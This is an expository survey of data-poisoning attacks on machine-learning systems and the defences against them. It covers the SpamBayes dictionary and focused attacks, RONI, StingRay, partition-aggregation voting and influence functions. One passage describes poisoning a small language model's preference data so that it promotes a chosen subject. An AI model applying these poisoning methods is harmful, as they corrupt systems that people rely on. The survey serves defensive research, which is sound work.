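An attacker who joins the exchange can send a false abnormal model filled with ordinary traffic. A site that subtracts this model removes normal patterns from its own model and begins to raise false alarms. Byte sequences found in any browser's request would probably be enough to make the site flag a large share of its visitors. Cretu and colleagues acknowledge the danger and leave it for later work, suggesting reputation systems or methods that tolerate some lying participants. They add that an honest partner can be broken into after joining. Ciocarlie's thesis assumes that the sites trust each other fully and that outsiders don't know who they are.

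A site could use its shadow server to classify any packet on which its own model and a partner's disagree. This would limit the harm a false model can do, but a large false model would send a lot of traffic to the shadow server, which is slow.

The exchange also fails if the attacker poisons every member at the same time. Cretu and colleagues think this would take too much knowledge and too many resources. Ciocarlie considers botnets, networks of up to 350,000 hijacked computers, and argues that even their owners would have a lot to lose, since partners might notice the same source addresses in their traffic. The knowledge may well be hard to get, but the attack needs few resources. Poisoning 50 sites for eight days at one packet per three-hour slice takes about 3,250 packets, which a single computer could send in seconds if they did not have to be spread out.

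### Regular updates and slow change

Updating the detector lets a long-lasting attack succeed sooner. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues let only the latest 25 micro-models vote. With equal votes and V at 0.35, an attack survives once it appears in 17 of the 25 slices, because the micro-models from the other eight give it a score of only 0.32. Reaching 17 slices takes about two days instead of eight. If the attacker then stops, the vote doesn't remove the attack until nine clean slices have arrived, so the attacker has more than a day to use the exploit.

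If a site adds a harmless page whose requests are unfamiliar to the micro-models, those requests must also appear in 17 slices before the vote keeps them. *Online Training and Sanitization of AD Systems*, a short account of the updating scheme by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, mentions this delay. A window of W slices admits new content once it has appeared in about (1 − V) × W of them, whether it is an exploit or a new course page. A longer window slows the attacker down but also produces more false alarms each time the site changes.

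Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues say they cannot distinguish a legitimate change from an attack that slowly pollutes most of the micro-models. They think the attacker would have to know, guess or find by trial and error how fast the model adapts. This would hardly hinder an attacker using a fixed packet, who could send it every hour and test the exploit now and then. Payl and other detectors that keep averages are also vulnerable to a subtler attack in which each packet shifts the average a little. Some outlier filters have the same weakness.

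### Voting on predictions

Later researchers kept the idea of training many models on separate parts of the data but changed what the models vote on. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide a labelled training set into k parts and train a classifier on each. They remove no data and train no final model. All k classifiers label each new input, and the most common label is the output.

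A hash function assigns each example to a part. It turns the example's content into a number, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, and the remainder after dividing that number by k gives the part. The assignment depends only on the example, so adding or deleting one example cannot move any other to a different part. Levine and Feizi also fix the order of the data and the random choices made in training, so that training on the same part always produces the same classifier.

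The guarantee follows in a few lines. Suppose that the winning label has n₁ votes and its closest rival has n₂. An attacker who adds or deletes r examples changes at most r parts, and so at most r votes. In the worst case, all of these move from the winner to the rival, leaving n₁ − r against n₂ + r. The winner cannot lose as long as

n₁ − r > n₂ + r, or equivalently r < (n₁ − n₂) / 2

If a tie would go to the winner, r may also equal half the margin. With 250 classifiers and a vote of 150 to 60, the margin is 90, so no set of 44 additions and deletions can change the label, whatever the examples contain. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition. Since the margin cannot exceed k, the guarantee covers at most k/2 changes.

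Cretu and colleagues' slices partly have this property. If the slices have fixed lengths and equal votes, one inserted packet changes at most one micro-model, so an attack that all the clean micro-models flag needs at least 65 copies to survive a vote of 100 micro-models. But this limit applies only to the decision to keep or remove a packet. The site then trains a single detector on everything it kept, and nothing limits how much one surviving packet can change that detector. Levine and Feizi hold the vote after training, so a poisoned part of the data never controls more than one vote.

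Hashing also puts a thousand identical packets in the same part, where they poison only one model, so the mirela attack in its original form would fail. An attacker can spread the copies over many parts by changing a byte or two in each, which takes almost no effort. The guarantee allows for this, since it assumes that every poisoned example lands in a different part, but it cannot cover an attacker who can add as many examples as they like.

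Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, address that case by again dividing the data by time while keeping the vote on predictions. They assume that attackers cannot forge the date on which an example arrived. If each model learns from one month of data, an attack that lasts t months can change at most t votes, however many examples it contains. They tested this on 191,939 HuffPost news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the models had to sort into 41 categories. With the latest 24 monthly models voting, they could guarantee a sizable share of the predictions against attacks lasting up to six to nine months. Accuracy was already low, at about 54 percent for a model trained on the latest month alone, and voting reduced it only slightly.

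Time slices can thus support a guarantee if the models vote on the final decision. The attacker again has to persist, now for a proven minimum time. An intrusion detector that worked this way would have to run every incoming packet through dozens of micro-models, each trained on only a few hours of normal traffic.

### What partitioning costs

More parts allow a larger margin but leave fewer examples for each classifier. Levine and Feizi measured this on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The last column gives the number of training images that could be added or deleted with at least half of the test images still labeled correctly.

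| Data | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

A classifier trained on only 20 digits is right half the time, and 3,000 such classifiers do well when they vote together. Photographs are harder to classify. When the training set of photographs was split into more than 50 parts, the individual classifiers became so weak that the combined accuracy fell and the guarantee covered fewer changes. Even the best version covered only nine changes among 50,000 images.

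Accuracy falls much less if the attacker can change only labels, because every classifier can then learn from all the images and take just the labels from its own part of the training data. On CIFAR-10, this method gave 89 percent accuracy with 1,000 parts and tolerated 392 changed labels. It would not suit email or network traffic, where the attacker writes the content.

This drawback may be partly unavoidable. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, voting over partitions comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided the classifiers need as few training examples as possible.

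*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies partitioning to graph neural networks, which classify items partly by the links between them. On a standard collection of linked research papers, plain partitioning of the labels into 100 parts cut accuracy to just over 20 percent. The paper's improved method raised it to between 70 and 80 percent in most cases.

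Levine and Feizi's proof assumes that a single bad example can change a classifier's vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information about the individual classifiers to calculate tighter guarantees against changed labels. When those classifiers were robust, dividing the training data into a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than dividing it into many small ones, and needed far less training.

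In *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (2025), Bena, Anisetti and colleagues question whether poison should be spread evenly. They note that guarantees sometimes require more than 1,000 models, and propose scoring each example for signs of poisoning and using the scores to decide which model trains on it. In their experiments, this was more robust than existing ensembles, even with a moderate number of models, if the training set was itself robust enough. The attacker changed labels without tailoring the attack to the defence, so an attacker who adapted to it might do better.

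Partitioning can also protect a model against more changed examples than the proofs cover. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested this on OLMo-1B, a small language model, using preference data (records of which of two answers people prefer). An attack that altered 10 percent of the data to promote a chosen subject, such as Starbucks, succeeded between 9 and 47 percent of the time against a single model. It succeeded less than 3 percent of the time against 20 models trained on separate parts of the data and voting on each word or word fragment. By Levine and Feizi's reasoning, 20 votes can guarantee protection against at most ten changed examples, so this improvement has been shown only against one existing attack, which was not designed to defeat voting.

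## Rejecting messages that harm performance on held-out mail

A spam filter's training mail has labels, unlike the network traffic in the voting experiments, so an organisation can test directly whether a new message makes the filter worse. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues proposed RONI as a defence against an attack that ruined the SpamBayes filter with very few emails. RONI runs this test on every candidate message.

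### How SpamBayes scores a word

SpamBayes breaks each message into tokens, which include words, pieces of web addresses and parts of the header. It records whether a token occurs in a message and ignores how often. For each token w it first computes a raw score:

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / [N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w)]

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those that contain the token w. The raw score is 0 for a token found only in ham and 1 for a token found only in spam.

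A word that has appeared once, in a spam message, would get a raw score of 1 on very thin evidence. SpamBayes therefore pulls the score towards a neutral value:

f(w) = [s · x + N(w) · P(w)] / [s + N(w)]

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the token. The prior x is 0.5 by default, and its strength s is 1, so the prior counts for as much as one message. A token the filter has never seen scores 0.5.

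To classify a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the n chosen scores by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent statistical tests:

S = 1 − F(−2 · sum of ln f(w))

H = 1 − F(−2 · sum of ln(1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + S − H) / 2

F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. The message score I ranges from 0 to 1. By default, SpamBayes marks a message as ham if I is at most 0.15, as spam if I is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

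Several other filters learned in the same way, including BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin. SpamAssassin also used hand-written rules, so corrupting its learner would probably do less damage.

### The dictionary attack

Paul Graham, whose 2002 essay inspired the SpamBayes scoring rule, doubted that spammers could get past a filter by adding innocent words. He argued that the most innocent words are those of a person's own friends, family and work. These words differ for each recipient, and spammers cannot find them out (quoted in Graham-Cumming, 2006, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*).

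The dictionary attack gets round this by including every word the recipient might use. It also has a different aim, which is to make the filter block so much ordinary mail that users switch it off. Training on the attack messages, correctly labelled as spam, raises the spam score of every word they contain.

Nelson and colleagues derived the attack from two properties of the scoring rule. Adding one word to an attack message does not change the scores of other words, and raising a word's score almost never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include as many words as possible.

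They tried three word lists. The first, which they called optimal, contained every possible token. Nobody could send a message containing all of them, so they simulated its effect. The second was the 98,568 words of the Aspell spelling dictionary, and the third was the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an internet discussion system. The Usenet list included slang and common misspellings that a dictionary leaves out.

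The training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on Enron's email. After Nelson and colleagues added 101 copies of the Usenet message, about 1 percent of the total, SpamBayes misclassified 36 percent of ham. Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), repeats the experiment and reports 37 percent for the same list, 96 percent for the optimal attack and 18 percent for Aspell. A shorter list of the 25,000 most frequent Usenet words reached 19 percent, slightly more than the Aspell dictionary, which is four times as long.

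The scoring rule explains why 1 percent is enough. Suppose a word occurs in 4 of the 5,000 ham messages and in no spam. Its score is 0.10, and 101 attack messages raise it to 0.96. The score of a word that occurs in 2,000 of the ham messages rises only to 0.05, so the word remains good evidence of ham. The attack messages make up about 2 percent of the spam, so a word previously absent from spam becomes a sign of spam if it occurs in less than about 2 percent of ham. Most words in a language are at least that rare, and so are many names and technical terms in a person's work email.

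Counting messages understates how much text the attacker has to send. At 204 attack messages, or 2 percent, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. The shorter Usenet list reduced this to 1.8 times.

### Measuring the harm done by one message

RONI decides whether to train on a candidate message as follows:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 held-out messages at random from the mail already available, half of them spam in each case.
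2. Train a filter on the 20 messages, classify the 50, and count the errors.
3. Train a second filter on the same 20 messages plus the candidate, classify the same 50, and count again.
4. Repeat with new draws until there are five, and average the change in errors.
5. Reject the candidate if the average harm exceeds a cut-off.

Twenty messages would be far too few for a working filter, but they make the test sensitive. Take a word that occurs in 4 of 10 ham messages and in none of 10 spam messages. Its raw score is 0, and its smoothed score is

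(1 × 0.5 + 4 × 0) / (1 + 4) = 0.10

Now add one attack email that contains the word. There are 11 spam messages, one of which has the word, so the raw score becomes 10 / (10 + 44), or about 0.185. The smoothed score is

(1 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.185) / (1 + 5) ≈ 0.24

With 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, a word that was equally common in ham would occur in 2,000 ham messages. One attack email would raise the word's score from 0.00025 to 0.00075, and the filter would treat it as before.

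The effect is larger on words that the small filter has never seen. They start at 0.5, so SpamBayes ignores them. A single attack email containing such a word gives the word a raw score of 1 and a smoothed score of 0.75, which counts as evidence of spam. Suppose a held-out ham message has ten words that score 0.10 and forty that the filter has never seen. At first only the ten familiar words count, and the message scores close to 0. After the filter trains on an attack email containing all fifty words, the ten score 0.24 and the forty score 0.75. The message score rises to about 0.94, so the filter marks it as spam. A filter trained on 10,000 messages would already have stable scores for most of those words, so one more email would seldom change its classification.

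### The first test

Nelson and colleagues ran RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each variant. Every attack message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cut-off between those two numbers would have rejected all the attack messages and kept all the ordinary spam.

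The held-out sets contained about 25 ham messages each, so the attack messages caused the filter to misclassify at least 27 percent of the ham, and the worst of the ordinary spam caused it to misclassify nearly 18 percent. An ordinary message could do this much harm because the training sets had only 20 messages. Any spam added to such a small set introduces new words, some of which also occur in legitimate mail.

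Nelson and colleagues called these small experiments preliminary. They would have judged any cut-off on the same messages that produced the gap between 4.4 and 6.8, so a fresh batch of spam might have crossed it. They did not report testing any ham as candidates, although rejecting ham also damages the filter. All seven attacks were versions of the same idea, and none was designed to pass RONI. The defence failed against the focused attack, which uses only words expected in one particular message.

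RONI also needs a pool of mail that is mostly clean. If 1 percent of the pool consists of dictionary messages, a random draw of 20 contains at least one about 18 percent of the time. At 10 percent, nearly nine draws in ten do. The filter trained on such a draw without the candidate has already learned the attacker's words as spam, so adding the candidate makes little difference. An organisation that starts using RONI well into an attack would first have to find some older or hand-checked mail.

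### A larger repetition

Barreno and colleagues published a larger test in 2010 with a more careful way of setting the cut-off. They started from a clean inbox of about 1,000 messages and assessed another 1,000 as candidates. Each filter trained on 100 messages instead of 20 and classified 100 held-out messages. The researchers averaged the results over three pairs of training and held-out sets.

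RONI's cut-offs came from 50 ordinary messages set aside for calibration. RONI measured how much each message changed the number of ham messages and the number of spam messages classified correctly. For each count, the cut-off was three standard deviations below the median change, and a candidate that fell below either cut-off was rejected. Setting the cut-offs this way requires no examples of the attack, which an organisation would not normally have.

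RONI again rejected every dictionary message. Each one lay more than five standard deviations from the median, so the result did not depend on the exact cut-off. The table shows how SpamBayes classified test mail when attack messages made up 1 percent of the training set.

| Training mail | Ham marked ham | Ham marked spam | Ham marked unsure | Spam marked spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no RONI | 97% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 80% |
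| Aspell attack | 66% | 12% | 23% | 98% |
| Usenet attack | 47% | 24% | 29% | 99% |
| Optimal attack | 4.6% | 83% | 12% | 100% |
| After RONI, with or without an attack | 95% | 0.3% | 4.6% | 87% |

The attacked filters catch nearly all the spam because they have learned to treat most words as signs of spam. RONI gives the same result in every case because it removes all the attack messages.

It also removed 2.8 percent of the ordinary ham and 3.1 percent of the ordinary spam. If the changes had followed a normal distribution, a cut-off at three standard deviations would have rejected about 0.1 percent of each. Ordinary messages with unusually large effects are evidently much more common than that, and estimating the spread from only 50 messages adds error.

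Discarding that mail made the filter slightly worse on ham and, surprisingly, better on spam. Barreno and colleagues suggest that some ordinary messages confuse the filter more than they help it. A simpler explanation also fits the figures. The removals may have shifted all the scores a little towards spam, so that the filter caught more spam and became unsure about more ham.

RONI may wrongly reject some messages that the filter particularly needs. The first examples of a new kind of spam differ from earlier spam and may share words with ham, so training on them can cause errors at first. Barreno and colleagues warn that RONI might reject these messages even when a user has labelled them correctly, which would slow the filter's response to the new spam. They did not measure how often this would happen.

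Nelson's thesis reports the same experiment. The SpamBayes study later became a chapter, *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), in a book on attacks against machine learning.

### The cost of testing every message

Ordinary training processes each message once. In the 2010 test, RONI trained three new filters for each candidate, using 101 messages per filter, and ran each filter on 100 other messages. Testing 1,000 candidates therefore takes 303,000 training steps and 300,000 classifications. Barreno and colleagues found that RONI increased training time by two orders of magnitude in a program they had not tried to optimise, which agrees with this count.

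SpamBayes learns by counting, so a program can avoid much of the work. It can add the candidate's tokens to the counts of an existing small filter, classify the held-out mail, and subtract the tokens again. Each candidate then requires three short updates and 300 classifications. If a computer classified 100 messages a second, it would take a little over eight hours to test a week's intake of 10,000 messages, and several computers could share the job. An organisation that retrains once a week would probably have time for this.

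Using small training sets also reduces the computation. For a learner that cannot simply adjust its counts, testing each of 10,000 messages by retraining on all the others would take about 100 million training steps. Barreno and colleagues left open whether even the test with small training sets was worth running, since that depends on how likely an attack is and how much computing power the organisation can spare.

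### Moving the thresholds instead

Nelson and colleagues also tested a dynamic threshold defence, which keeps all the training data. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both ham and spam, but if spam still tends to score higher, new thresholds might separate them again. Nelson credits this defence and an early version of RONI to work that Udam Saini described in a 2008 master's thesis.

The organisation splits its training mail in half, trains a filter on one half, and scores the other. For any possible threshold t it computes

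g(t) = (spam scoring below t) / (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t)

This is the share of errors at threshold t that are missed spam. It is close to 0 when t is low and close to 1 when t is high. The organisation puts the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95. For example, if 5 spam messages score below 0.7 and 95 ham messages score above it, g is 0.05 at 0.7, so that is the lower threshold. Mail between the two thresholds is marked unsure. Nelson and colleagues also tried 0.10 and 0.90, which narrow the unsure range.

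With these thresholds, the filter never marked ham as spam, however strong the attack, and it marked only a moderate share of ham as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1 percent of the inbox. A user would have to search the unsure mail for legitimate messages and would see nearly all the spam there, much as if the filter were switched off, which was the attacker's goal.

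RONI did far better against this attack, since the filter trained on the remaining mail still marked 87 percent of spam as spam. But moving the thresholds takes much less computation, because it requires training only one extra filter in total, while RONI requires several for every message.

### Reactions from filter developers

Spam filter developers had heard warnings about poisoning before and had reason to be sceptical. In 2004 a conference paper by Wittel and Wu reported that adding 50 common English words could get a spam message past SpamBayes. On the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, Skip Montanaro could not see why. According to a message quoted in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks* (Pitt, 2004), most such words should score between 0.4 and 0.6, so the filter should ignore them. This is a fair objection to adding words to evade a trained filter, but it does not apply to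 the dictionary attack, which changes the words' scores.

Graham-Cumming, who worked on the POPFile filter, reviewed the published attacks in 2006 and concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". His own experiment supported the claim that it was impractical. He flooded a filter with spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word, to dilute the scores of genuine spam words. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. The dictionary attack made a filter useless with about 100 messages, so his claim that poisoning was impractical no longer held in general.

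The same review describes an earlier attack similar to the dictionary attack. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used for training. The filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that were spam, fell from 84 to 67 percent in one test and from 94 to 84 percent in another. They proposed ignoring common words, or moving the score of any word an attacker could easily guess towards 0.5. Ignoring only the most common words would not stop the dictionary attack, because rarer words cause most of its damage. Neutralising every guessable word would counter more of the attack, but doing this for a list of 90,000 words would leave the filter few ordinary words to learn from.

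Justin Mason, one of the three, posted the 2008 paper to the SpamBayes mailing list that April. In his message, *interesting paper* (Mason, 2008), he said that the attack was very similar to the 2004 one and that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. He wondered how large the attack messages had to be and suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message. He also thought RONI might be worth implementing against the less targeted form of the attack.

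A limit on the number of tokens per message would have affected little ordinary mail. Nelson found that fewer than 1 percent of the ham messages in the test collection had more than 5,000 tokens, though its compilers had removed many attachments. But an attacker can divide the dictionary among several messages. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, delivering the 90,000 Usenet words once would take 18 messages. Delivering them 101 times would take about 1,800 messages, or some 15 percent of the training set instead of 1 percent. The limit makes the attack more laborious and easier to notice, but doesn't prevent it.

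A week later another list member, Van Gasse (2008), replied in *interesting paper* that he already did something like RONI "just intuitively" on the few occasions when he trained a filter by hand. A person choosing training messages would skip an email containing an entire dictionary, but an organisation that trains automatically on everyone's mail has nobody to make that choice.

Mason observed that spammers were not using the attack, which may have been true of most of them. But Nelson's thesis reproduces four messages, received by colleagues between 2006 and 2010, that look like attempts at it. They are long strings of unrelated words, mostly rare ones in three of the four, with no link and nothing for sale. Nelson considers them strong evidence that some people were trying to poison filters, but adds that his colleagues did not see enough of them to harm a large commercial service such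 as Gmail or Hotmail.

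## Poison that does no measurable harm one example at a time

RONI measures the errors a message causes on held-out mail, so it misses an attack that causes errors only on other mail. Nelson and colleagues themselves reported this failure with their second attack, the focused attack, whose emails RONI could not distinguish from ordinary spam.

### An attack on one future email

The focused attack makes a filter block one particular legitimate message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep competing bids from reaching a client. The contractor sends the client spam containing the names of the rival companies, their products and their employees. The client's filter learns those words as signs of spam and blocks the bids. If the bids follow a common template, the contractor can guess more of their words.

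To measure the attack, they chose 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and started each time from a clean inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. The simulated attacker guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability and copied the headers from real spam. When the attacker sent 300 emails and knew 30 percent of the target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60 percent of the targets. The paper describes 300 emails as 16 percent of the inbox, but they are 6 percent. When the attacker knew half the words, 100 emails caused the filter to misclassify 32 percent of the targets. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 targets.

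Partial knowledge is enough because SpamBayes scores each word separately. Suppose a word occurs in 25 of the 2,500 ham messages and in no spam. Its score is 0.02, and 300 attack emails containing it raise the score to 0.91. The scores of words the attacker fails to guess fall slightly, because the attack adds spam messages that don't contain them. The score of a word that occurs in 25 ham and 25 spam messages falls only from 0.50 to 0.47, so the guessed words outweigh the missed ones.

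RONI detects almost none of this. Suppose one ham message in 500 uses the vocabulary of the bids. RONI's five trials contained about 125 held-out ham messages, so the chance that at least one resembles a bid is about 22 percent. If one does, and the attack email causes the filter to misclassify it, the average harm is one error over five trials, or 0.2 messages per trial. By the same measure, ordinary spam caused up to 4.4 errors, so a cut-off strict enough to reject the attack email would also reject much of the ordinary spam.

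A larger held-out set would not help much, because messages like the bids would still make up only one in 500. The client could add old bids to the held-out set, but only after working out which mail an attacker might want to block.

### Harmless-looking examples that work together

StingRay, an attack from *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018), changes a model's decision on one chosen item and leaves its other decisions almost unchanged. The attacker can't choose the labels of the poisoned examples, so StingRay uses examples that an honest labeller would label the way the attacker wants.

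Suppose an attacker has written a malicious Android app and wants a malware detector to pass it. The attacker collects benign apps that resemble it and adds a few of the malicious app's features to each (ten in the experiments), such as permission to change the phone's contacts. Different apps carry different features, and together they teach the detector to treat the whole set of features as normal. The attacker also runs a test much like RONI's on each poisoned app and discards any that does too much harm by itself.

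Suciu and colleagues checked the labels by submitting thousands of altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. Of the 11,847 apps whose original versions VirusTotal still considered benign, 89 percent kept that label after alteration.

They attacked four systems: an image classifier, an Android malware detector, a program that uses Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software flaws somebody will exploit, and one that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. They then tried three defences. The first was RONI, which they ran without a clean held-out set, lowering its cut-off in stages. The second, tRONI, requires the defender to know already which item the model got wrong. It draws small training sets that lead to the right answer on that item, adds one candidate example to each, and rejects the candidate if too many of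 the retrained models get the item wrong. The third was voting by micro-models.

In the last three columns, the first number is the share of successful attacks that the defence reversed. The number in brackets is the model's performance after cleaning, as a percentage of its performance before the attack.

| System | Poisoned examples per attack | Attacks that succeeded | RONI | tRONI | Micro-models |
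|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 16 | 70% | not feasible | not feasible | not applicable |
| Android malware | 77 | 50% | 0% (98%) | 15% (98%) | rejected all the data |
| Software exploits | 7 | 6% | 0% (97%) | 40% (67%) | 0% (33%) |
| Data breaches | 18 | 34% | timed out | 20% (96%) | 55% (91%) |

RONI reversed none of the attacks. tRONI did best on the exploit predictor, where it reduced the model's performance by a third. Suciu and colleagues do not say how many good examples each defence threw away, so the drop in performance is the best available measure of that loss. RONI also often ran out of time on the malware detector, so the results there cover only the 97 successful attacks for which it finished. For the image classifier, either version would have had to train more than 50,000 neural networks at every cut-off.

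tRONI can miss the poison even though it tests the right item. Suppose the malware detector flags every app that scores above 0, the malicious app scores 1.0, and each poisoned app lowers that score by 0.05. Adding one poisoned app gives 0.95, so the detector still flags the malicious app and tRONI records no harm. Adding twenty brings the score to 0, and the malicious app gets through. Testing groups of examples would quickly become impractical. A training set of 10,000 examples contains about 50 million pairs, and in this case even a pair would only lower the score to 0.90.

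Lower cut-offs catch weaker poison but also reject more harmless examples, and the attacker can respond by making each poisoned example weaker and sending more. tRONI may have done better on the exploit predictor because those attacks used only seven examples on average, so each one had to do more harm.

Restricting what the attacker could change was more effective than any of these defences. Attackers of the exploit predictor could post on Twitter but could not edit the public databases, and only 6 percent of their attacks succeeded. Attacks on the breach predictor succeeded 63 percent of the time in one scenario and 5 percent in another where the attacker could influence fewer features. All these figures are for an attacker who knows the model and its training data completely.

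### Mail that is already poisoned

RONI measures less harm from an attack email if the mail it draws on is already poisoned. When a word is new to a 20-message training set, adding one attack email that contains it raises the word's score from 0.5 to 0.75. If the set already contains two attack emails with that word, a third raises the score only from 0.83 to 0.875.

Removing messages one at a time has the same problem, because the remaining attack emails keep the score high. Trying every way of dividing just 20 spam messages into clean and poisoned ones would take about a million tests.

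Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks*, raised this objection to RONI and proposed a defence for filters poisoned from the start. They assume that a mail provider automatically labels everything from known spam addresses as spam. An attacker who controls such an address can send emails full of words typical of ham. The filter they studied stores one set of word frequencies for ham and one for spam, so the attack emails distort its only set for spam.

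Their defence fits two sets of word frequencies to the spam, so that the attack can collect in one of them:

1. Set the first group's word frequencies to those of all the mail labelled spam, and the second group's to those of the ham.
2. For each message labelled spam, calculate how likely it is to belong to each group.
3. Recalculate each group's frequencies from its likely members, and repeat from step 2 until the results settle.
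4. Keep both groups only if they describe the mail so much better than a single group that the gain justifies the extra parameters.
5. Discard the group whose messages mostly fit the ham frequencies better than their own.

This procedure needs no held-out set and judges messages in groups. Miller and colleagues tested it on about 8,000 ham and 8,000 spam messages, adding up to 100,000 attack emails. The attack emails were made of words drawn at random according to their frequency in ham. The defended filter was about as accurate as an ordinary one against weak attacks and far more accurate against strong ones. In an easier test, the defender had a clean filter and knew which messages were new. The defended filter's accuracy stayed near 90 percent throughout, while the ordinary filter's fell rapidly beyond 20,000 attack emails.

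At that point the attack emails outnumbered the real spam by about five to two, and they all came from the same word distribution, which makes them fairly easy to separate. Miller and colleagues did not test a small, focused attack. A second group needs another 19,080 word frequencies, so step 4 accepts it only if the attack is large or distinctive enough to justify them. The method also needs clean ham, because it uses the ham to recognise the attack.

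Li, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, removed that last requirement. They fit several groups to every class and minimise a single cost over the whole training set:

cost = (number of parameters) × ½ ln(number of examples) − log-likelihood of the data

The log-likelihood measures how well the groups describe the data. If moving a group's examples to another class, or deleting the group, lowers the defence's objective function, the defence treats the moved examples as poisoned. It therefore works without any data known to be clean, even if the attacker has poisoned several classes. But it covers only indiscriminate attacks by an attacker who does not know about the defence.

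### Estimating an example's effect without retraining

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, revived a formula from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s that makes RONI's kind of comparison much cheaper. It estimates how removing one training example would change a model's loss on a test example, where the loss is a number that says how wrong the model is. The defender needs to train only one model, on all the data:

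change in test loss ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

- **∇L(z)** is the gradient of the loss on the training example z, which gives the direction and strength of that example's pull on the model's parameters. Examples that the model fits badly pull harder.
- **H** is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. Multiplying by its inverse increases the effect in directions where the other examples offer little resistance.
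- **∇L(test)** describes how the loss on the test example responds when the parameters move.
- **n** is the number of training examples, since each contributes one n-th of the average loss.

The formula follows from the fact that the training examples' gradients average to zero at the best parameters. Removing z takes ∇L(z)/n out of that average, and the parameters shift by about H⁻¹∇L(z)/n to bring it back to zero. Multiplying that shift by the test gradient gives the change in test loss. If the result is negative, the model would do better on the test example without z.

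The average of 100 numbers is a model with one parameter if the loss is half the squared distance from the average. Suppose the average is 2, one of the numbers is 12, and the test number is 0. The gradients are −10 for the 12 and 2 for the test number, and H is 1. The formula estimates that removing the 12 changes the test loss by 2 × (−10) / 100 = −0.2. Recalculating the average without the 12 gives a change of −0.197.

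For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. For a small neural network, where the formula's assumptions do not hold, the correlation between the two was 0.86.

They also tried a version that needs no held-out set. They reversed the labels of a random 10 percent of 4,147 emails and ranked every email by its influence on the loss for that same email. A person checking the emails in that order would have repaired the labels sooner than one checking at random or starting with the emails the filter fitted worst. Random label errors are easier to find than StingRay's poison, though, because StingRay's labels are correct.

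Influence partly solves the problem of harm that appears only in combination. The loss changes even when the classification doesn't, so an example that moves a score by 0.05 gets a small influence instead of none. But many harmless examples have equally small influences. Adding up the influences of a group can also give badly wrong answers. Suppose 20 of the 100 numbers are 12s and the average is still 2. The formula gives each 12 an influence of −0.2, for a total of −4, but the loss on the test number is only 2 and can't fall below 0. Removing all 20 lowers it by about 1.9. Koh and Liang left the effect of large groups as an open question.

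The formula also requires a test example, so a defender who doesn't know the target has the same difficulty as with RONI. And because the model was trained on the poison, it may fit the poison so well that the poison's gradients and estimated influence are close to zero. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) addresses both problems. It rescales influence so that well-fitted examples no longer score too low, which often improves the estimates at least tenfold. It then looks for inputs whose predictions depend on a group of unusually influential training examples, since these are probably targets. The defender doesn't need to know the target in advance, but the target must be among the inputs examined.

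### Filters based on influence

Some recent methods start from examples of the behaviour they are meant to prevent. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) ranks training examples by their influence on a set of known unsafe samples, removes the highest-ranked ones and retrains the model. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses influence to find training text that makes a language model toxic, and suppresses the effect of that text during training. These methods suit harms that a defender can describe beforehand. They would not protect a particular company's bid, because nobody would have included that bid among the target samples.

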